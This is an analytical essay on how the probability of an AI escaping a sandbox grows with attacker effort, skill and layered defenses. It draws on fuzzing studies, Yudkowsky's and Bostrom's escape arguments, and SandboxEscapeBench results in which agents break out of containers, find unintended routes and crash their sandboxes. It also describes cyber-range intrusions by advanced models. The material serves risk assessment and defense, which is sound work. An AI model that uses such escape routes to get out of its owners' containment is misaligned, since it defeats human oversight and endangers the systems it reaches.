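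"Exponential cost" describes the effort of finding one new bug after another, but an attacker may need only one, so it offers only limited reassurance. In a sandbox with a single remaining bug, doubling the search nearly doubles the chance of escape as long as that chance is small. An attacker with 100 times the resources of the previous one could then have almost 100 times the chance.

Böhme and Falk's example has a similar problem. They imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 2.5 million machines for a month, 100 times as many as it was using, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. They calculate that an attacker with 100 times as many machines as Google would then find at most five more, which follows from the straight line. They also estimate that an attacker with only twice as many machines as Google would have a chance of about 15% or less of finding one. That looks too low, because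 five bugs over a hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, so the chance of finding at least one should be closer to 50%.

The law also held less well on the six programs that Böhme and Falk fuzzed with AFL. They counted the test inputs that AFL saved because they reached new behavior, and in three of the six programs even exponentially more machines did not produce a linear gain in that count. In the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, a library for reading XML files, the amount of code reached suddenly began to climb faster. When they extended that run to three months, they found that the growth followed two straight lines with different slopes. A forecast from the first line would have been too low, and the early data showed no sign of the change.

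### Years of continuous fuzzing

Those experiments lasted hours or months, but OSS-Fuzz has run for years. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions from March 2017 to January 2025, covering 878 projects with at least a year of data each. By default, the sessions typically run for around ten minutes a day.

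The detection rate was high in the early sessions because many bugs were already in the code when a project joined. All of the models predict this steep start. The share of code that the fuzzers reached kept growing with more sessions. Shirai and colleagues also cite a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which code coverage grew roughly logarithmically, as it did in most of Böhme and Falk's runs. But coverage is only a proxy for bugs, and the bug counts include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

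The later years are harder to interpret because the projects kept changing. Shirai and colleagues found that bugs were more likely to turn up when coverage had changed, whether up or down. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found in 2021 that recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing. So when a fuzzer keeps finding bugs in a project after five years, most of them may be recently introduced. Continued discoveries are therefore poor evidence that any single version has an unlimited number of bugs, and an attacker searching one frozen version of a sandbox should expect the rate of discovery to fall more steeply.

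An attacker who can choose among many programs has a much easier job. In *Fuzzing at Scale*, Nikolić and Jain (2024) tested about 5,000 Ubuntu programs, running two fuzzers for three days each on one 30-core machine, and found 4,908 bugs in 675 of them. They argue that finding bugs this way takes less effort because continued testing of any one program gives diminishing returns, so it is better to test many programs briefly. A program confined in one sandbox can't switch targets when the search slows, unlike someone trying to break into any one of a thousand differently built sandboxes.

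### Why logarithmic growth has to stop

Logarithmic growth is slow but has no upper limit, so it cannot continue forever when the pool of bugs is finite. At one new bug per doubling of effort, a pool of 25 is empty after 25 doublings, or about 34 million times the original effort, so the straight line has to flatten before then. Lohn and Jackson, who use power laws to describe discovery by different kinds of searcher, accept that real discovery rates must eventually fall for the same reason, though perhaps not for many years.

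LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so in Böhme and Falk's tests on 25 programs it could count at most 25 vulnerabilities. The count still rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of search effort. A logarithmic curve can therefore fit well even when the pool of vulnerabilities is small, as long as the search has not yet found much of the pool.

In the gamma formula, the bend comes when effort reaches roughly b × exp(1/a), by which time searchers have found a little under two thirds of the bugs. With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the bend comes at about 28 units of effort, so it would be easy to see. With a = 0.05 and the same b, it comes at nearly 500 million units, so growth would look almost logarithmic over the first six orders of magnitude of effort.

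Under a purely logarithmic law, escape from any sandbox becomes certain with unlimited effort. Suppose one sandbox has a finite pool with N = 0.2, a = 0.05 and b = 1, and another follows the logarithmic curve that starts out the same way, with A = 0.01. After 1,000 units of effort, the chance of escape is 5.7% for the first and 6.7% for the second. You would have to attack thousands of similar sandboxes to tell those two figures apart reliably, even though the chance eventually levels off at 18% for the first and approaches 100% for the second. At this attacker's speed, however, reaching even a 50% chance of escape from the second sandbox would take about 10^30 units of effort, so the difference between the two limits would matter only to an attacker who found the hard bugs far more easily.

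## What does a more intelligent attacker change in the model?

So far we have varied the attacker's effort and kept its skills fixed. A more intelligent attacker could gain speed, aim, or reach. With more speed, it makes more attempts per hour. With better aim, it chooses its attempts better, so hard bugs become easier to find. With more reach, it can find kinds of bug that it would never have found before, however long it searched. Only reach raises the limiting escape probability for that attacker.

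### Speed, aim and reach

Speed multiplies the discovery rate of every bug by the same number. If an attacker escapes within E hours with probability P(E), one ten times as fast does so with probability P(10E). The curve doesn't change when plotted against attempts instead of hours. Running the same fuzzer on more machines is close to a pure gain in speed. Aim multiplies some rates more than others, and matters most when it helps with hard bugs. Reach gives a positive discovery rate to bugs the attacker previously couldn't find.

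A hypothetical sandbox has an average of 0.02 easy bugs, 0.2 hard bugs and 0.3 obscure bugs, and each number follows a Poisson distribution. The original attacker finds each easy bug at a rate of 1 per 100 hours and each hard bug at a rate of 1 per 100,000 hours. It doesn't understand the obscure bugs, so it never finds them. Finding any one bug is enough to escape.

| Attacker | 100 hours | 10,000 hours | 1,000,000 hours | No limit on effort |
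|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.3% | 3.8% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Speed: finds everything 10 times as fast | 2.2% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Aim: finds hard bugs 100 times as fast | 3.1% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Reach: finds obscure bugs as fast as hard ones | 1.3% | 6.5% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

Greater speed and better aim get the attacker to the 19.7% escape probability sooner, but they don't raise that limit. Greater reach roughly doubles the limit to 40.5%, but it makes almost no difference in the first 100 hours, so a short test could miss its effect completely. No attacker can exceed 40.5%, because that is the chance that the sandbox has any usable bug.

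In practice, aim and reach are hard to tell apart. A fuzzer could in principle find any bug that some input triggers. But if the bug needs one particular string of 20 bytes, a random guess is right about once in 10^48 tries. Someone who reads the code may be able to work out the string in an afternoon. This is technically better aim, since the fuzzer's rate was above zero, but it has the same effect as wider reach at any feasible number of tries.

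### Lohn and Jackson's discovery model

Lohn and Jackson use two numbers to describe a searcher. The discovery rate after t weeks is

R = C × t^(−α)

where C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly it falls. The number of vulnerabilities found between weeks T1 and T2 is the integral of this rate:

S = C/(1 − α) × [T2^(1 − α) − T1^(1 − α)]

Lohn and Jackson call a searcher with a small α creative, because it keeps finding new vulnerabilities after the easy ones are gone. But they point out that α and C also depend on the software. A large C can mean a skilled searcher or a program with many bugs, and a large α can mean a searcher with few techniques or a program in which some bugs are much easier to find than others.

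The total levels off when α is above 1 and grows without limit when α is below 1. For simple fuzzers, Lohn and Jackson give α values of 2 to 4. In their shorter policy brief, they use 3 and estimate C at about 85.5 from an 18-day run on the video software FFmpeg. After its first week, such a fuzzer would find only about 43 more vulnerabilities, however long it ran. For the whole group of people in bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, they use an α of 0.4 and a C of about 6, which gives ten finds in the first week.

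The other two scenarios involve imaginary AI systems. One has the same α as the bounty hunters but works ten times as fast, and the other has the same C but an α of only 0.04. At a constant rate of attempts, the fast system does ten weeks of human searching every week. With α at 0.4, ten times as much searching produces about four times as many finds (10^0.6).

| Searcher | Found in 1 year | Found in 10 years |
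|---|---|---|
| Bounty hunters (C = 6, α = 0.4) | 107 | 426 |
| Ten times as fast | 426 | 1,697 |
| More creative (C = 6, α = 0.04) | 278 | 2,531 |

The fast system leads at first, but the creative one overtakes it after a little over three years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that funders should favor speed over creativity. They argue that a fast tool can help a software company remove bugs before release, while a creative one may keep giving attackers new bugs for years afterwards.

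That advice depends on the supply of bugs being practically endless. If a program has 1,000 bugs and each has a constant discovery rate, the k/E ceiling from the previous section limits discoveries to about 370/t per week after t weeks. The bounty hunters' curve would reach this ceiling after about 18 years and the creative system's after about 17 months. In a finite pool, an α below 1 can only hold for a while, and a creative searcher working for the defenders could eventually use up the bugs too.

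The exponents for fuzzers also have a problem. They come from an experiment that ranked each program's bugs from easiest to hardest and estimated how steeply the chance of finding a bug fell with its rank, not how steeply the rate of new discoveries falls over time. Suppose a fuzzer finds the bug at rank i at a rate proportional to i^(−3). After n attempts, it will have found most of the bugs down to a rank proportional to n^(1/3), so its rate of new discoveries falls as n^(−2/3). By the same reasoning, exponents of 2 to 4 for rank become 0.5 to 0.75 for time.

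These values are all below 1, so the fuzzer's finds wouldn't level off either, and the gap between fuzzers and people is much smaller than Lohn and Jackson's numbers suggest. The straight lines that Böhme and Falk found when they added machines correspond to an α of 1, which is also far from 3. The distinction between speed and creativity is still useful, but these numbers give little support to the claim that simple fuzzers soon run out of bugs while people don't.

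### What the bounty data measured

The human exponent comes from *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016). They collected the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies. Most programs had a surge of reports in the first weeks. After that, the typical number of bugs found per week fell as t^(−0.40), a curve that explained 79% of the variation. Among the exceptions, Twitter's rate was almost constant, and reports to the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

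Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours people spent searching, so t is calendar time, not search effort. They also found that hunters moved on to newer programs. In their simplest regression, each program launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report that month to each existing program. The companies were presumably also changing their software, which would have added new bugs. An α of 0.4 therefore describes how a market behaved, and may be a poor guide to how quickly a steady search by skilled people slows down.

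Their findings about individual hunters are more relevant to reach. Within any one program, a hunter's chance of finding another bug dropped quickly with each find. But the program's total grew slightly faster than the number of hunters: doubling the hunters was associated with about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues infer that each person brings a particular mix of skills, finds the limited number of bugs that suit it, and then gets stuck. Brady and colleagues had suggested the same about software testers.

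If that is right, an AI system that combined the skills of many hunters would search more like the crowd than like any one person. But the evidence is only suggestive. Hunters may stop because a newer program offers easier money, and programs with more bugs may attract more hunters.

### The case for a steep rise

People worried about highly intelligent AI have long argued that no box would hold it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible*, gives the standard reply to proposals to isolate an AI in a computer, which is that "Humans are not secure systems". A superintelligence would persuade someone to let it out, if it didn't do something more creative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to trick its keepers. According to Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he doubts that people could keep such a "genie" in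 its bottle "even for a short time".

The escape curve excludes persuasion, so the relevant part of the argument is that an AI might find a more creative way out. In one of Bostrom's examples, described in a summary published by IEET, a technology think tank, an AI could move electrons around inside its own processor to produce radio waves and use them to influence other devices. This would extend the attacker's reach, because designers who had checked only the sandbox's software would not have counted the processor as a transmitter. A known remedy is a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

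Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* is told from the perspective of those inside the sandbox. People in a world where the average IQ is 140 notice the stars changing and work out that they are receiving a message. In the 2024 adaptation, *That Alien Message The Animation*, the senders are less intelligent beings who run the people's world as a simulation. The people study the senders for millions of years of simulated time, exploit flaws in the senders' systems and escape.

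A user called titotal, commenting on a post by Writer (2024) introducing the adaptation, objected that the people in the story have a whole universe of computing power, while a real AI has only what its owners give it. In the model's terms, the prisoners in the story have an enormous amount of search effort as well as intelligence. Limiting an AI's computing power limits that effort, but an attacker with much better aim may not need much of it.

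*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considers containers for testing AI systems with general abilities like a person's. Developers test a system partly to find out how intelligent it is, so they have to build the container before they know. The container must therefore stay secure even if the system is much more intelligent than they expected.

An AI might escape its sandbox while pursuing an unrelated goal. Babcock and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. Bugs in the game are part of the AI's world, and human players have already used them to run their own code. An AI that did the same might find that it could score even higher by exploiting the software underneath the game, and so end up on the host computer. Babcock and colleagues also mention RowHammer, in which a program corrupts a computer's memory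 just by carrying out certain computations. Even a sandbox with perfect code could fail this way if the hardware is vulnerable. They still think that combining existing protections could go a considerable way towards solving the problem.

Escape can require several skills at once, which is another reason to expect a steep rise. An attacker may have to find a flaw, recognize that it is useful, turn it into a working exploit and combine it with others. If it lacks any skill it needs, its chance of escape is zero. Suppose an escape takes three independent steps, and an attacker succeeds at two of them 90% of the time but at the third only 1% of the time. Its overall chance is 0.8%. If it improves to 90% on the third step alone, its overall chance rises to 73%.

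WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* reports that specialists have usually needed months or years to find, validate and weaponize a zero-day, but systems based on language models are starting to automate several parts of the process together. An attacker tested on only one skill could therefore look far from success just before it acquires the last skill it needs.

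### Why the rise has a limit

An attacker cannot exploit a bug that doesn't exist, however intelligent it is. In the three-step example, the chance of escape rises to 73% only if the sandbox has all the flaws the attacker needs. If there is only a 2% chance that it does, the same improvement in skill raises the overall chance of escape from 0.02% to about 1.5%, and perfect skill at every step would raise it only to 2%.

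This reply is correct, but an owner can't easily use it to put a number on the risk. People estimate how many usable bugs a sandbox has from the kinds of bug they know about. Before anyone knew about RowHammer, even a careful owner would have left it out, and the estimated limit would have been too low. A more intelligent attacker may show that the owner underestimated the number of bugs, even though it doesn't add any to the sandbox.

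How much this matters depends on whether there are many kinds of bug that people can't find. Mozilla reported that elite human researchers could have found all of its AI-found bugs, which suggests that there may not be many, at least in Firefox. In the model's terms, AI had given Mozilla speed and better aim, but no reach beyond that of the best people. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* likewise describes the gains from that spring's models as faster discovery and more of it. But searches at roughly human level are weak evidence about what a far better attacker could find.

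### What computability theory rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues seem to prove that no sandbox could hold a superintelligence. They imagine a procedure, Harm(R, D), that decides whether a program R will harm humans when given input D. Then they construct a program that runs any chosen computation and does something harmful if that computation finishes. Deciding whether this program is harmful means deciding whether the computation finishes, which is Turing's halting problem, so no procedure can give the right answer for every program.

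However, they use "containable" to mean that some control strategy can stop the machine from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and let it act otherwise. That is a problem of predicting what a program will do, not of whether a sandbox has bugs. They start their discussion from a best case in which people can already contain the AI perfectly, and ask whether those people could then verify that it was safe to release. Their proof also assumes that the chosen computation can't affect the outside world while it runs, which amounts to assuming a working sandbox.

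A sandbox can let a program run and block each forbidden action when the program attempts it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

Computability theory implies that no general procedure could correctly certify every possible sandbox. Like Spring's argument, this doesn't rule out proofs about a particular sandbox. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research center that studies existential risk, points out that engineers have already verified that one operating system is correctly implemented.

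Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate in judging harm to any level above zero. In a 2016 version of the paper, they note that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to put the limiting escape probability of a particular sandbox at 100%, or at any other value.

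### Steep compared with what?

How steeply escape probability climbs also depends on whether effort is plotted on a linear or logarithmic scale. If the attacker needs only one bug, the curve is steepest at the start on a linear scale, because each further hour adds less than the one before. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, as Böhme and Falk described for a single bug.

The curve of escape probability against model generation depends on how much each generation improves. Suppose a sandbox has one usable bug, and each generation of AI finds it ten times as fast as the last. Every generation gets the same number of hours, and the first has a 0.1% chance of escape.

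| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug certainly exists | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| The bug exists with probability 5% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

If each generation were twice as fast as the last, the same rise would take about 13 generations instead of four. The danger would appear to grow slowly, even though the sandbox would be the same.

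The two rows have the same shape, so a steep rise is compatible with a low limit. In the second row, the next few generations could be far more dangerous even if most attacks continue to fail indefinitely. Early failures don't help much in deciding which row applies. If the first two generations each made 20 attempts at the same sandbox, the chance that all 40 would fail is about 80% if the bug exists and 100% if it doesn't.

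## How often do AI agents escape in tests, and how does a larger budget help?

Researchers can measure an escape curve directly by putting AI agents in sandboxes with known weaknesses and recording how many get out on a given budget. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench to do this.

### Eighteen containers with a way out

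In each of the benchmark's 18 tasks, an agent inside a container tries to read a file on the host. The host is a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside a second sandbox. Four tasks have a weakness in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software or settings for a single container, and six in the kernel. People had already documented every type of weakness, and the researchers wrote a working solution for each task to confirm that escape was possible.

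The agent has a command line and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container, but it can't search the web. It knows that it is in a container and should try to escape, but it doesn't know which weakness is present. Nobody tries to stop it. Each model got five trials per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per trial.

A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The six tasks at levels 1 and 2 mostly involve careless settings that a professional could exploit within half an hour. Seven tasks are at level 3 and five are at levels 4 and 5, the hardest of which would take a professional one to two hours.

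The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, escaped in 50% and 49% of their trials. Both escaped 40% of the time on the seven tasks at level 3 and never on the five tasks at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5's overall rate therefore implies that it escaped in nearly every trial on the six tasks at levels 1 and 2.

Elsewhere, the paper gives Opus 4.5's success rate as 56% instead of 49% and doesn't explain the difference. Errors interrupted 13 of the model's 90 trials. If the 49% figure includes all 13 as failures, leaving them out would raise the rate to about 57%, which is close to 56% but not an exact match.

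Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of trials and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27%, although it was newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, and it often asked for authorization partway through, whereas Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2's score therefore partly reflects its tendency to stop early.

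Many trials cost about $1 each, so anyone free to retry can afford many attempts. The easy tasks also resemble mistakes that people make in practice. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of these first results, notes that such settings can easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built prototypes.

While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used known kernel bugs other than the one the task was meant to test. The researchers had deliberately chosen old, flawed software and knew which weakness each container was supposed to have, but they still undercounted the ways out. They then closed these four routes.

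### Finding a weakness and using it

In the model, a bug's discovery rate r_i covers both finding the bug and exploiting it. Marchand and colleagues separated the two by repeating the tests with a hint that identified the weakness, so the agent only had to exploit it.

With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint made both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 much faster, which suggests that agents spend much of their early effort looking for the weakness. With larger budgets, the hint still helped Opus 4.5, whose success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, but GPT-5 did about as well with or without it. The researchers guess that GPT-5 finds useful information about its surroundings while it searches, and that a hint makes it narrow its search too soon.

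Finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5, but not all of it, which limits the gain from better search alone. If an agent spends 80% of its time finding a weakness and 20% using it, finding the weakness instantly would make the agent only five times as fast.

Finding a weakness is also easier here than it would be in a well-maintained sandbox, because the agent only needs to recognize a type of weakness that people have already described publicly, often with example code. The experiment doesn't show how long the same agent would take to find a zero-day.

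### How sharp steps make a smooth line

The success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. Marchand and colleagues calculated this by working out how many trials would have succeeded if they had stopped every trial at a given number of tokens. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of Opus 4.5's took over 100.

They warn that this smooth trend is an average over many weaknesses, and that any single one may behave quite differently. For example, a sandbox that no agent has escaped on a budget of 100,000 tokens may still have a usable vulnerability.

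For example, suppose a test has ten tasks, each with a token threshold below which the agent always fails and above which it always succeeds. The first threshold is 2,000 tokens and each later one is double the one before, so the tenth is 1,024,000. The last column of the table shows the results for the tenth task if the agent instead found that task's bug at a constant rate of 1 per 1,024,000 tokens.

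| Token budget | Average over ten tasks | Tenth task, with a threshold | Tenth task, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 16,000 | 40% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 64,000 | 60% | 0% | 6.1% |
| 256,000 | 80% | 0% | 22.1% |
| 1,024,000 | 100% | 100% | 63.2% |

Each fourfold increase in budget adds 20 percentage points to the average success rate, so the average rises in a straight line on a logarithmic budget scale. But the success rate on the tenth task stays at zero until the budget reaches the task's threshold, then jumps to 100%. If that task's weakness were the only one in your sandbox, you could learn very little about your risk from the average.

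The slope of the line also depends on how the designers chose the tasks. If each threshold were four times the previous one instead of twice, a fourfold increase in budget would add only 10 points, even though the agent was no worse. Böhme and Falk's straight lines for fuzzers similarly came from S-shaped curves for individual bugs.

If escapes occur at a constant rate, testing gives some warning, since five trials of 256,000 tokens each would produce at least one escape about 71% of the time. But a thousand such trials could produce none if escape requires a threshold budget larger than 256,000 tokens.

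Real tasks seem to include both kinds. In one level 3 task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which Marchand and colleagues interpret as a threshold, a minimum amount of work the agent must do to get out. In one level 2 task, successful runs varied widely in length, as you would expect if the agent is trying things until one works.

An attacker's best way to divide a token budget depends on whether the task needs a minimum number of tokens per attempt. If it needs 500,000, an attacker with 2.5 million tokens will fail every time with 25 attempts of 100,000 but succeed every time with five attempts of 500,000. If the discovery rate is constant instead, only the total matters.

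### Forty times the budget

Within two months of publishing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested several stronger models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per trial. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once on every task, including the five at levels 4 and 5 where GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had never succeeded. By comparison, the best scores on Cybench, an earlier set of hacking challenges, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

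The paper compares two figures that measure different things. Mythos Preview's 100% is the share of tasks on which it escaped at least once in five trials, while Opus 4.5's 56% is the share of all trials that succeeded. A model that escapes in 40% of its trials on a task has a 92% chance of escaping at least once in five. Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 trials, so its success rate per trial was about 84%. It also had up to 40 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5. The improvement from 56% to 84% is still large, but it comes from both a better model and a bigger budget.

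On the easier tasks, the success rate rose with the logarithm of the budget until it reached 100%. On the harder ones, it levelled off. Many of the failed trials ended because the agent crashed its own sandbox while trying to break out and could do nothing more, so the plateau may not reflect a limit on the agents' ability.

| Model | Failed trials, out of 90 | Failures in which the agent crashed its sandbox |
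|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

Crashes alone can make an escape curve level off. Suppose an agent escapes at rate r and crashes the sandbox at rate c, and the trial ends with whichever happens first. The chance that it has escaped by effort E is

r/(r + c) × (1 − exp(−(r + c)E))

which approaches r/(r + c) as E grows. With one escape per 10 million tokens and one crash per 20 million, a trial succeeds 21% of the time within 2.5 million tokens and 67% of the time within 100 million. A larger budget would hardly help after that. But if the agent gets five fresh sandboxes, its chance of escaping from at least one is 99.6%.

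That is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview. All of its failures involved a crash, and within five trials it escaped at least once on every hard task. These runs don't show how high its curve would have gone in sandboxes that didn't crash. The researchers had checked that every task had a solution, so the curve can't have levelled off because some tasks were impossible. The evidence for the other models is more mixed. Without causing a crash, Opus 4.6 failed 11 trials and GPT-5.5 failed 17, so some of those failures may reflect limits in the models' abilities.

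Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent. The success rate per trial is therefore the better measure when the owner investigates a crash, but the chance of at least one success is more relevant when software automatically restarts the sandbox and the agent tries again.

They also suggest that each step carries a small risk of a crash, which becomes noticeable only over very long runs. This seems plausible, although crashes typically came early, at a median of 11% of the way through the run. The new runs could be 40 times as long as the original ones, so a crash at that point may still have come after an original run would have ended.

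### From never to every time

A test from late 2026 shows that success on a hard target can change abruptly. The AI Security Institute runs cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for testing attackers. One of them, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended. Its 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An early version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten.

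The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes. Constantin gives the details:

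| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Once a model succeeds every time, further improvement can still be measured in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

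The test conditions helped the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards, meant to stop the public versions from doing this kind of work, were off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended company could be considerably harder to break into.

Zero Energy also tests network intrusion, not sandbox escape. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as an enterprise network. Such a network has many machines, accounts and settings, and an attacker may get in through any weak combination of them. A good sandbox exposes far less to the program it confines. The result is strong evidence that the newer models can find routes that nobody planted and keep working on an attack for many hours, and both abilities would help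 with an escape. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would get out of a virtual machine.

A broader test of the older two models shows a more gradual rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes zero-day challenges on real software and hardware, reports that success on the "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. An average over many targets can rise moderately even as one target goes from safe to defeated, which is the risk for someone who relies on a single sandbox.

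### What planted weaknesses leave out

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench has a usable weakness that the researchers put there. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents find and use weaknesses. It doesn't measure how many bugs a well-maintained sandbox contains.

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that an up-to-date sandbox has a weakness about as hard to exploit as the planted ones. Opus 4.5's success rate of 49% would then mean a 2.5% chance of escape per trial, and Mythos Preview's 84% would mean 4.2%. If a container has one of the careless settings from the easy tasks, the weakness certainly exists, so the benchmark results apply almost directly.

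The success rates may not carry over to a maintained sandbox. People had already found and written about the planted weaknesses, while the bugs left in a well-tested sandbox are the ones that earlier searches missed. According to the AI Security Institute, every successful escape in the first round used a vulnerability that was already public, so some of the agents' success may come from memory. In one of the unintended escapes, a model recalled a publicly known login key and the web address for downloading it. The institute keeps a private set of tasks for its own tests, which should make it harder for models to rely on remembered solutions.

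Marchand and colleagues used fairly simple agents, and say that web search, lasting memory or better planning tools might improve the agents' results. They also left out attacks on the hypervisor and the hardware. A trial against a fully patched virtual machine with no planted vulnerabilities would test the sandbox as well as the agent, but a failure could mean either that no usable bug exists or that the agent missed one.

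## Do more layers and longer exploit chains hold back a strong attacker?

Marchand and colleagues ran their containers inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped a container still faced a second barrier. Security engineers call this defense in depth. Mozilla relies on it for Firefox because "no layer is bulletproof", and it is why escaping a browser usually takes an exploit chain.

If an attacker gets through each of k layers with probability p, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is p^k.

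| Chance of getting through one layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.0125% |
| 43% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| 79% | 62.4% | 49.3% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 85.7% |

The last three rows can describe the same sandbox under increasing attack effort. In the earlier example, where a sandbox had three usable bugs on average, the chance of escape was 43% after 1 unit of effort, 79% after 10 and 95% with no limit. Suppose the owner stacks three such sandboxes and the attacker applies the same effort to each layer as to the single sandbox. An attacker with 1 unit per layer succeeds less than a fifth as often as before, but one with unlimited effort still escapes 86% of the time. The owner would need 59 layers to reduce the unlimited attacker's chance to 5%.

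The first row is close to the limit for the other sandbox in that example, which had only 0.05 usable bugs on average. With three layers of that quality, even an attacker with unlimited search capability has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of escaping.

Layers therefore limit the risk from every attacker only if at least one of them may have no usable bug, because a strong enough attacker gets through any layer that has one. A single very good layer can protect better than several mediocre ones. If an attacker has a 95% chance of getting through each of two layers and a 5% chance of getting through a third, the combined chance is 4.5%, and nearly all of that protection comes from the third layer. The Cloud Security Alliance reports a similar view among Anthropic's researchers, who think that protections that only make an attack slow and tedious lose their value against a tireless machine,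 while protections that block the attack outright still work.

### Why effort usually adds up

Each new layer often only adds to the attacker's work, rather than multiplying it as the product rule might suggest. Suppose each of three layers has 1,000 possible weak points, only one of which works. An attacker who can tell when a layer has been breached needs at most 1,000 tries per layer, or 3,000 in total. One who learns nothing until the whole chain works may have to try all one billion combinations. A fourth layer would add up to 1,000 tries for the first attacker and multiply the second attacker's work by 1,000.

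Software attackers are usually closer to the first case. They can run a copy of the software on their own machine, switch off the outer layers and study one layer at a time. When Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, worked on a two-bug exploit chain for phones, one researcher found a bug in an audio decoder in less than two days, and another found a bug in a driver in less than one (Project Zero, 2026). Turning bugs into a working exploit takes more time, but an attacker can do much of that one bug at a time too.

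The next table gives the chance of escape when each layer has exactly one usable bug, each bug takes 1,000 hours to find on average, and the attacker works through the layers in order.

| Hours of search | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

Going from one layer to three only triples the average time to escape, from 1,000 hours to 3,000. But it makes a 100-hour attack about 600 times less likely to succeed, because the attacker would have to get lucky on all three layers within those 100 hours.

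Longer chains also make the chance of escape rise more steeply with attacker speed. If an attacker becomes ten times as fast, its chance of escape within 100 hours rises about sevenfold with one layer and more than 500-fold with three. So when escape takes a long chain, many failed attacks by slow attackers are weaker evidence of safety against fast ones.

### Longer chains in browsers and phones

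Some evidence suggests that attackers now need longer chains. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. Fifteen were in phone operating systems, up from nine in 2024, partly because several chains discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities as attackers tried to reach well-protected parts of the phone.

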